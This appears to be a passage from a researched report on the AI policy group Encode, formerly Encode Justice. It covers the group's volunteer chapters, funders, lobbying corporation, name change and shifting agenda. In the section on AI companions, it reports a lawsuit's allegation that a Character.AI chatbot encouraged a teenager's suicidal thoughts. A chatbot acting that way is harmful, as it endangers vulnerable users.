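It seems that the national group offered a name, contacts and some shared projects, and that students chose their own local campaigns. The two levels could therefore end up working on different issues. In June 2024 the national group was working on catastrophic risk through SB 1047. Siri's plans for the near future were a national campaign on facial recognition and a local one on the surveillance of immigrants, and every project she described would have fitted the group's 2021 agenda.

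The North Carolina chapter was only one of more than 50, and others may have taken up catastrophic risk. But the Oregon and Georgia chapters had joined the same EFF alliance, which suggests that they too were interested in digital rights.

### What became of the chapters

Encode does not seem to have announced that it closed the chapters or made them independent. The EFF interview is the last clear evidence of an active chapter.

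Susan Crown Exchange's *RT Youth Power Fund Selects New Cohort of Youth Leaders* (2025), a February 2025 grant announcement, later described the group as a "global network of volunteers". This is weak evidence, because Hopelab's *Young Leaders in Technology Granted $2 Million* (2023), about the fund's previous round, had used the same description almost word for word.

By May 2026 Revanur was speaking of the volunteer network in the past tense, and nobody on the July staff page had a job running chapters. Encode therefore most likely gave up the chapter model between the middle of 2024 and the spring of 2026. Some chapters may have carried on without Encode, since they already chose their own campaigns, and others may have ended when their leaders went to college.

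### Why Revanur gave up the volunteer model

Revanur gave 80,000 Hours two reasons. One was that the work rarely produced political results. She said it had been exciting to get many people in one state to act or call their member of Congress, but building networks of unpaid students was "really, really hard". Overall, she thought the benefits didn't justify the effort.

The group's record supports her view, since Proposition 25 would almost certainly have failed without the students, and the Minneapolis council voted unanimously for a ban after others had led the campaign. Lobbyists also benefit from staying in the job for years. Revanur complained that technology companies' lobbyists had built relationships over as many as 15 years. A high-school volunteer will usually leave for college within three or four.

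But the volunteers gave Encode Justice access and press attention that a new policy group with three employees would have lacked. Revanur got a seat at Vice President Harris's 2023 roundtable as the leader of a youth movement, and the group emphasized on its website that she was the youngest civil-society leader invited. Politico and TIME were interested in her for similar reasons.

Her other reason was that she couldn't honestly claim to be "the voice of the people". Opinions about AI differ widely, she said, and many people have only a vague sense of what they think. She now prefers to bring together organisations that already have firm views and let them speak for themselves. For example, mothers whose children died after using AI companions can tell legislators directly what happened.

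This was a change from the old website, where Encode Justice promised to reimagine "our generation's collective AI future". It is a good reason not to claim to speak for a generation, but a weaker reason to stop organising students. A group with 1,000 members can speak for those members and admit that other young people disagree. Child-safety groups don't represent all parents either, although a bereaved mother clearly has an authority on her own subject that a student volunteer reading from a script lacks.

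Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Revanur, suggested that Encode had made the change at the wrong time. She said the public was "incredibly angry" about AI, and that she would have expected a grassroots group to use that anger better than an organisation working on the inside.

Encode's coalitions partly address this, because its partners have members who can call legislators and fill hearings. But those members will turn out for their own causes. A parents' group that fights for limits on AI companions may not do much for a rule about how companies use unreleased models, and Encode has few people of its own to call on for the subject it cares about most.

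Revanur said in the interview that no political issue was growing faster in importance than AI. She did not expect it to decide many votes in the 2026 midterms, but she thought it eventually would, and an organised membership would then be worth more. That does not necessarily mean Encode should have kept its old network, because many of the students were too young to vote and a membership built to influence elections would have needed many adults.

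### Who works at Encode now

Seven of the ten people listed on the July 2026 staff page worked in Washington. A volunteer had boasted on the old website that Encode Justice worked at the grassroots while most AI policy organisations were "cloistered away in Silicon Valley or DC".

Two of Encode's policy staff came from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel, has also worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and held a fellowship in biosecurity, the prevention of dangerous outbreaks. Brian McGrail, the senior policy counsel, had been a senior adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce. Ben Snyder, a policy adviser, had researched biosecurity at Texas A&M University.

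Other staff had worked in government or helped run policy organisations. Seve Christian, who directs Encode's work in California, spent seven years on the staff of the state legislature. Claire Larkin was chief of staff at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Jesse Rothman, who manages coalitions for AI safety laws, last directed a task force on AI at the Council on Criminal Justice, a job closer to Encode's origins in algorithmic justice.

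The leaders are younger and more closely connected to the student years. Revanur is still president, and the two executive directors are Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen. Gandhi helped write AI 2030, whose authors were all 22 or younger. He has a computer science degree from Indiana University and has held technical jobs at NASA, the consulting firm Deloitte and a nuclear energy company. Billen studied data science, political science and Russian at American University. None of the ten lists a chapter role in their biography.

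Encode took up catastrophic risk in 2023, long before most of its professional staff arrived, so hiring them doesn't explain the change. It had only three full-time employees in October 2025. Its leaders had chosen the new subject by then, and they hired people who already knew it.

### From fiscal sponsorship to a lobbying corporation

Encode Justice began with almost no money. The only grant Metz specified in 2021 was for $5,000. InfluenceWatch, relying on Politico's May 2023 profile, says the group's main early funder was Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, but gives no amount or starting date. Revanur still described a lack of capital in September 2021, so Omidyar Network's grants were probably small at first or came later.

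The group also had a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that accepts donations for a project and manages its accounts. This lets a few students raise money without first setting up a charity. According to InfluenceWatch, in 2023 Encode Justice was a project of Future Incubator, which the left-wing advocacy group March On ran jointly with its youth-led Future Coalition. The Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund (2026) says Future Incubator helps with finance, staffing and legal compliance.

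That fund, which pools money from several foundations to support youth groups, gave Encode Justice a share of $2 million in August 2023. An equal split among the 26 recipients would have been about $77,000 each. The fund's contributors included Omidyar Network and the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and Meghan Markle set up.

The arrangement with March On lasted at least until the second half of 2024, when another donor recommended a grant for Encode Justice that was to be paid to a charity, the March On Foundation.

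By the following spring, a separate organisation, Encode AI Corporation, was lobbying Congress. It became a registered lobbying client on March 1, 2025, and reported spending $50,000 on federal lobbying from April to June (U.S. Senate, 2025). That figure doesn't include the group's work in state capitals. Its lobbyists, Gandhi and Billen, worked on federal preemption, the Take It Down Act (a law against sexual images shared without consent), and proposals in the annual defence bill about AI and weapons of mass destruction. According to Congress.wiki, a website that compiles lobbying records, the corporation has also hired an outside firm, HillNorth.

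Congress.wiki lists the corporation as a 501(c)(4), a federal tax category for organisations that can make lobbying their main activity but whose donors generally can't deduct their gifts. A 501(c)(3) charity offers the deduction but has to limit its lobbying. A 501(c)(4) therefore suits a group that works mainly on passing laws. It is less clear whether Encode also has its own charity for donors who want the deduction, or still uses a sponsor.

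The corporate form also makes the money harder to trace. A 501(c)(4)'s public tax return must show its total income and spending but doesn't have to name its donors. Most of what is known about Encode's funders comes from the funders themselves and from a list on Encode's website.

### Did new funders come before the new agenda?

Funding could explain why Encode Justice changed its focus. Donors worried about catastrophic risk were giving large sums to AI policy groups, and a student organisation with little income had an obvious reason to seek their support. If so, their grants should appear before or around October 2023, when Encode Justice first warned publicly about losing control of AI.

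The known grants came later. InfluenceWatch copied the list of funders from the group's website that month: Omidyar Network, America's Promise Alliance, the We Are Family Foundation, the Princeton Prize in Race Relations and individual donors. None of these organisations is known mainly for work on catastrophic risk.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the earliest dated grant from a funder with that focus, a recommended $50,000 for Encode Justice in the second half of 2024. The fund helps Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, decide where to give. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) lists the largest dated grant, $250,000 for general support, with a publication date of February 1, 2025.

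| Date | Agenda | Money and legal form |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Bias and surveillance | One known grant of $5,000 |
| May 2023 | Public "pivot" towards generative AI | Omidyar Network reported as the main early funder |
| August 2023 | | Share of $2 million from the Youth Power Fund |
| October 2023 | First dated warning about loss of control | No catastrophic-risk organisation on the funder list |
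| May 2024 | AI 2030 | |
| Second half of 2024 | Legislature passes SB 1047 and governor vetoes it | $50,000 recommended on Tallinn's behalf |
| February 2025 | | $250,000 from the Future of Life Institute; renewed grant from the Youth Power Fund |
| March 2025 | | Encode AI Corporation registers to lobby |

By these dates, any grant from either funder came at least several months after the warning. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that a donor paid the group to change its subject. The timing better fits Revanur's own account, that the change came from using chatbots and rethinking her assumptions.

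Funding could still have had a subtler influence. Encode Justice wrote its October 2023 letter with the Future of Life Institute, which later became one of its largest known funders, so the two had a working relationship well before the grant. Encode's leaders may also have expected work on catastrophic risk to be easier to fund. These documents would not show earlier gifts from individuals, and the dates of support from some of the foundations that Encode now names are not public.

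Encode Justice was apparently not yet a favourite of this group of donors when Tallinn made his grant. The fund's advisers worked in three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. The Freedom track recommended $21,000, and the other two recommended nothing. The remaining $29,000 came from a calculation that averaged all the advisers' preferences. In the same round, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where Calvin and McGrail have worked, received a recommendation of about $1.6 million.

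Encode also kept at least one of its earlier funders. According to Susan Crown Exchange, the Youth Power Fund renewed its support in February 2025, four days after the date on the Future of Life Institute's grant. The fund's one-year grants that year were between $50,000 and $125,000, so the institute gave at least twice as much. Several months after the fight over SB 1047, the fund still described Encode as a coalition for "human rights, accountability, and justice."

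Encode was not among the 24 groups in the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund's next round, in April 2026. The fund gave no reason. Encode may not have applied, or it may no longer have seemed like a youth group. Its legal form could also have been a problem, because the fund supports organisations that qualify as 501(c)(3) charities.

The new money probably mattered more for what Encode could do next than for its agenda, which had already changed. A grant of $250,000 can pay for a few salaries, which a network of unpaid students had never needed. It helped the group work on the new agenda full time.

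### Accusations about funders

Critics have linked Encode to different interests. In 2023, InfluenceWatch stressed its "left-leaning" backers and described its aim as the "governance and censorship" of AI. In 2025, after OpenAI's subpoenas, Calvin denied that Musk had funded the group. Musk isn't among the funders Encode names, and no public document contradicts Calvin, but Encode doesn't publish a list of its individual donors, so outsiders can't confirm his denial.

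Encode says on its *Donate* page that it has a strict policy against taking money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies. It names seven funders, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The list no longer includes Omidyar Network, but it does include the Youth Power Fund, to which Omidyar still contributes.

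This policy would stop OpenAI or one of its competitors from paying Encode directly to support a law that hurts the other. It doesn't exclude everyone with a financial interest in the outcome. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, for example, but he isn't an executive there.

Encode also accepts donations from ordinary employees, and says it has received them from people at "all of the frontier AI companies" who want their industry regulated. These donors may own shares in their employers. If the gifts are small and come from several competing companies, they are unlikely to make Encode favour one of them. Encode hasn't published the amounts or a breakdown by company.

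## The new name and what remained of the earlier agenda

Encode Justice became Encode in the last three months of 2024. It doesn't seem to have announced or explained the change. The best evidence for the date is the name the group used in letters, press releases and court papers, and for several weeks it used both.

### Dating the change

Encode may have started using its short name in October 2024. The web page for its *Petition Urging House to Stop Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (2024) also holds several older posts. The group calls itself Encode Justice in an undated comment to the US Commerce Department about a plan to make developers of advanced AI report to the government, and Encode in a statement dated October 24, 2024. The comment is probably older, since it appears below the statement on the page. Encode could have edited the wording of either post later.

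The group still appeared as Encode Justice among the signatories of the Center for AI Policy's *11 Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024), labelled November 21. In its December 4 press release, *Petitions support the DEFIANCE Act and TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2024), the group called itself Encode in the announcement and Encode Justice in the description of the group at the end.

By December 27 the name change was complete on formal documents. The group's lawyers used only the short name in Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024). Encode's *What We Do*, a page on the group's old website, also used the short name early in 2025, but a homepage with the old name stayed online until at least September 2025.

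On its 2024 homepage, Encode Justice called its name a "guiding philosophy", meaning that people must "encode justice and safety" into technology. It also described its mission as "to encode, not end code", a pun that still works with the shorter name.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a few weeks before the October statement, and the presidential election took place while the group was changing its name. The timing doesn't show why it did so. But Encode Justice had first warned publicly about losing control of AI more than a year before it took the new name, so the name change followed the change of agenda.

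### How the group described itself

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it speaks for | Students worried about biased algorithms | "Our generation", as a worldwide youth movement | "The American people", as "a small advocacy team" |
| Harm it names first | Algorithms as "tools of oppression" | Algorithmic bias | Biological weapons |
| What it asks for | A federal ban on government facial recognition | The 22 goals of AI 2030 | Safety laws for frontier AI companies, including outside audits |
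| How it began | As a campaign against Proposition 25 | As a "single-issue campaign" against the same measure | With Revanur's realisation that advocacy would be crucial to "making AI go well" |

The 2021 column comes from the homepage sentence that Mic quoted and from interviews that year. The other two come from the group's own websites.

The group dropped "Justice" from its name before it stopped presenting itself as a youth movement. In the December court filing, Encode still described itself as "youth-led", with more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries. Two days later, in its press release about the filing, it called itself "America's leading youth voice" and said it wanted to maintain "American dominance" in AI. For an international summit in Paris in February 2025, it called itself "the leading global youth voice". Encode evidently adjusted these descriptions to its audience, so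 no single one is a reliable guide to what its leaders believed.

At about the same time as it changed its name, the group made a smaller change to how it described itself. It had called itself a movement for "safe, equitable AI" in the comment to the Commerce Department, but used "safe and responsible" AI in the October 24 statement and the December 4 release.

By August 2026 Encode no longer mentioned youth in its mission statement, where it warned that AI could enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty and escape human control. In 2024 it had listed bias, misinformation, damage to democracy and job losses before loss of control. Bias is missing from the 2026 list, although "individual liberty" could cover some of the old worry about surveillance. The group has been more consistent in saying it isn't against technology. In 2024 it denied being a "modern day Luddite movement",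 and in 2026 it called itself "pro-human pro-AI".

Encode's account of its founding also changed. An older Encode Justice biography of Revanur gave July 2020 as the launch date but no motive, while the 2024 homepage said she wanted to stop California from expanding its use of biased algorithms. Encode's 2026 staff page says she created the group when she realised that "strategic advocacy" would be crucial to making AI go well. Encode's *how a small team helped pass America’s AI safety laws* (2026) has nearly the same biography, except that it says advocacy would be crucial "as AI got more important". Neither 2026 biography mentions bail, Proposition 25 or racial bias.

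In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur supported the newer version, which presents a local fight over a scoring tool as the first step of a plan for AI as a whole. She said that even in 2020 she expected AI to become a top voting issue and thought it needed a "massive investment in politics and advocacy". She may well have thought so, but the volunteers had planned to fight one ballot measure, and in 2021 she told Metz that she recognised the larger challenge after the vote. The older version is more reliable on why the group began because it agrees with what she said at the time.

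### Issues kept, dropped and added

"Dropped" in the table means Encode has no dated project on the issue after the name change. Its staff may still care about it.

| Issue | Before the new name | During or after the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | Kept |
| Deepfakes | AI 2030, May 2024 | Petition to the House, December 2024 | Kept |
| Military AI | AI 2030, May 2024 | Nuclear weapons provision, December 2024 | Kept |
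| Pretrial scores | Coalition statement, October 2020 | None | Dropped |
| Facial recognition | Minneapolis hearing, February 2021 | Undated testimony, listed online in April 2025 | Dropped |
| Discrimination | AI 2030, May 2024 | A passing mention in court, December 2024 | Dropped |
| AI companions | None known | Statement on a teenager's death, October 2024 | Added |
| OpenAI's structure | None known | Court filing, December 2024 | Added |
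| Competition with China over standards | None known | Policy paper, early 2025 | Added |

The clearest picture of the agenda during the change is a post that Encode wrote after the November 2024 election, listing six priorities for the last weeks of that Congress:

- a right for victims of sexual deepfakes to sue
- a permanent legal basis for the federal AI Safety Institute
- a foundation to raise money for the government's standards agency
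- shared computing power for researchers
- standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus unnoticed
- human control over decisions about nuclear weapons

Only the first addressed harm AI was already doing to individuals. None addressed the use of algorithms by police, courts, landlords or employers, though the AI Safety Institute would have helped develop tests for bias as well as safety.

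The nuclear provision became law that December. Encode described its role in more detail in its announcement than on its staff page, saying it had helped develop "key aspects" of the text, worked with staff of the armed services committees in both houses, and led a coalition that included former defence officials and arms control experts. This is Encode's own account, but it is specific enough for the committees or the coalition's members to contradict.

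Facial recognition is the hardest item to classify as current or past work. In April 2025, Encode still listed testifying to legislatures and city councils for limits on the technology as an example of its work, but gave no dates or places. The group had testified in Minneapolis four years earlier, so the listing may refer to work done before the name change.

Encode's policy paper on China also warned that Chinese companies had shaped international standards for facial recognition, and that these standards could spread surveillance equipment across Africa. In 2021 the students had wanted to stop American police from using such systems. The new paper treated surveillance as a reason for America to compete with China, and asked for more money for the US standards agency and more standards meetings in the United States.

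Encode mentioned algorithmic bias in its December 2024 court filing, but named deepfakes, children's safety online and oversight of weapons systems as its own current work. A few months earlier, the group had promised on its old homepage to continue its "unfinished efforts to create a more equal and just world".

Encode kept teaching a little longer than it campaigned on bias. In early 2025 it was still advertising an AI course for independent educators and listing workshops with Chicago Youth Centers. Its 2026 homepage includes neither among its wins, which are mostly laws.

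Someone who joined Encode Justice to fight facial recognition could fairly object that the group gave up that fight without saying so. Encode could answer that the ACLU and other large organisations were already leading that work, while few groups were drafting laws on frontier AI. That division of work would be reasonable, but it differs from the older promise to address every kind of AI risk.

Revanur now even wants courts to adopt AI faster. She told 80,000 Hours that the executive branch will probably understand powerful AI before Congress and the judiciary do, and could gain too much power over them. She hopes that helping them use AI will preserve the balance of power.

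This doesn't have to contradict the 2020 campaign, since a judge can use AI to research a case without letting a score decide who stays in jail. But Revanur didn't say which tasks she had in mind, and a court rushing to keep up with the White House could let a score make that decision, as she feared in 2020.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Much of Encode's remaining work on present harms is about sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images made with AI. According to Encode, a single photograph of a fully clothed person is enough to make one, and 15 percent of children said they knew of another child at their school who had been a victim in the past year.

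Encode backed two federal bills on fake nude pictures of real people. The TAKE IT DOWN Act would make it a crime to publish such a picture and require platforms to have a process for removing it when the victim complained. The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue the person who made the picture and anyone who passed it on. They would have up to ten years to sue, because victims often discover such images late, and the court could keep their identities private.

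The bills partly make up for each other's limits. A prosecutor may decline to bring a case, and a lawsuit is of little use to a victim who can't identify the culprit or afford a lawyer. Removing the picture helps in either situation, though other people may already have copied it.

In December 2024 Encode and its ally ARI organised a letter from more than 30 groups asking House leaders to pass both bills, according to Encode. They also started a petition and expected thousands of signatures within a week. Encode held an event at the Capitol with three of the bills' Senate sponsors and Francesca Mani, a victim of deepfakes.

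The Senate had already passed both bills. The two groups had asked the House to send TAKE IT DOWN to the president by the end of the year, but it did not, and Donald Trump signed the bill after he took office. Encode says it "helped pass" the law, which is fair because it gathered allies and lobbied for the bill. But the bill had powerful sponsors in both parties, including the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, so it might have passed without Encode. Encode does not list the DEFIANCE Act among its wins.

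Like algorithmic justice, these bills address harm that falls very unevenly. Encode said that 99 percent of sexual deepfakes target women. But the students of 2021 worried mainly about institutions, such as a police department that relies on a faulty match, while a deepfake usually starts with one person who wants to hurt or exploit another. Encode argued that victims needed a right to sue individuals because so many people could now run the software themselves. Frontier laws take nearly the opposite approach and regulate a handful of companies.

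### AI companions and children

On October 24, 2024, Encode responded to the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged in a lawsuit that a chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and that the product's design had led to his death. Encode presented these claims as allegations.

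In the statement, Encode asked for more transparency in systems aimed at young users, more attention to safety in emotional chatbots, and immediate investment in prevention. It didn't propose a law or say how a company should meet these requests.

In early 2025, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and the Tech Justice Law Project complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Replika, an app that offers users an artificial friend or partner. They accused its owner, Luka, of deceptive and unfair business practices. Billen said the app promised to cure loneliness and treat mental illness but was built to exploit users for "their time, money, and personal data".

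The complaint relied on existing consumer-protection law, so the FTC could act without waiting for Congress. AI 2030 had recommended this use of existing laws. The complaint also fits the group's earlier concern with technology that is addictive to young people, a subject its volunteers had taught in schools in 2021.

Encode credits Billen on its staff page with work to "protect children amid the rise of AI companions", but names no law or company policy that changed as a result. Harm to children comes second in its 2026 mission statement, after bioweapons. Of the wins Encode lists, only TAKE IT DOWN is closely related to harm to children.

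### Performers, parents and the free-speech test

Encode seems to have done much less of its own work against AI copies of people's voices and likenesses, and this is probably mainly its allies' cause. The singers and actors Revanur mentioned were partners in the coalition against federal preemption, and Encode's 2026 homepage doesn't list a law on voice cloning.

The allies matter for frontier legislation because a bereaved mother or a famous actor can get a legislator's attention for a subject that otherwise sounds technical. The allies also have their own state laws to protect from preemption.

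Some of the relationships lasted. Encode and ARI organised the deepfake letter in 2024, then worked together against preemption. The consumer group Public Citizen signed the deepfake letter and, in September 2026, the letter to the Senate on binding standards for frontier AI. One shared signatory doesn't prove that the first campaign won support for the second, since Public Citizen may have backed both on their merits.

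Encode issued the Setzer statement and campaigned on deepfakes months before the Senate vote on the state-law moratorium in July 2025. This timing is also evidence against the cynical reading that Encode took up children's safety only to recruit parents. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode was looking for political candidates who took catastrophic risk seriously and also had ambitious plans on job losses and children's safety, a combination she said had been hard to find.

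Her interviewer, Qureshi, worried that such a broad coalition could dilute Encode's aims until it asked only for what everyone could accept. Revanur called this a "fair concern" but said Encode keeps clear internal limits on what it will support, and that trust makes disagreements easier to settle. A partner who dislikes a line in a bill will call to ask about it, and often accepts it after hearing the reasons. That trust may help Encode defend a frontier bill, but a partner who accepts a clause out of trust may not fight for it when industry lobbyists want it removed.

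Free speech is the limit she discussed in most detail. Some rules that protect children can restrict what adults say or read. A platform that faces penalties for leaving up a sexual deepfake may remove a lawful picture after a false complaint, because deleting it is faster than checking it. A law that keeps children off companion apps may require every adult to prove their age, which makes it harder to use the apps anonymously.

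Calvin checks partners' bills for such conflicts. Revanur said Encode values free speech and children's safety equally, but she didn't explain how it decides when a bill restricts too much speech, or name one it had refused to support.
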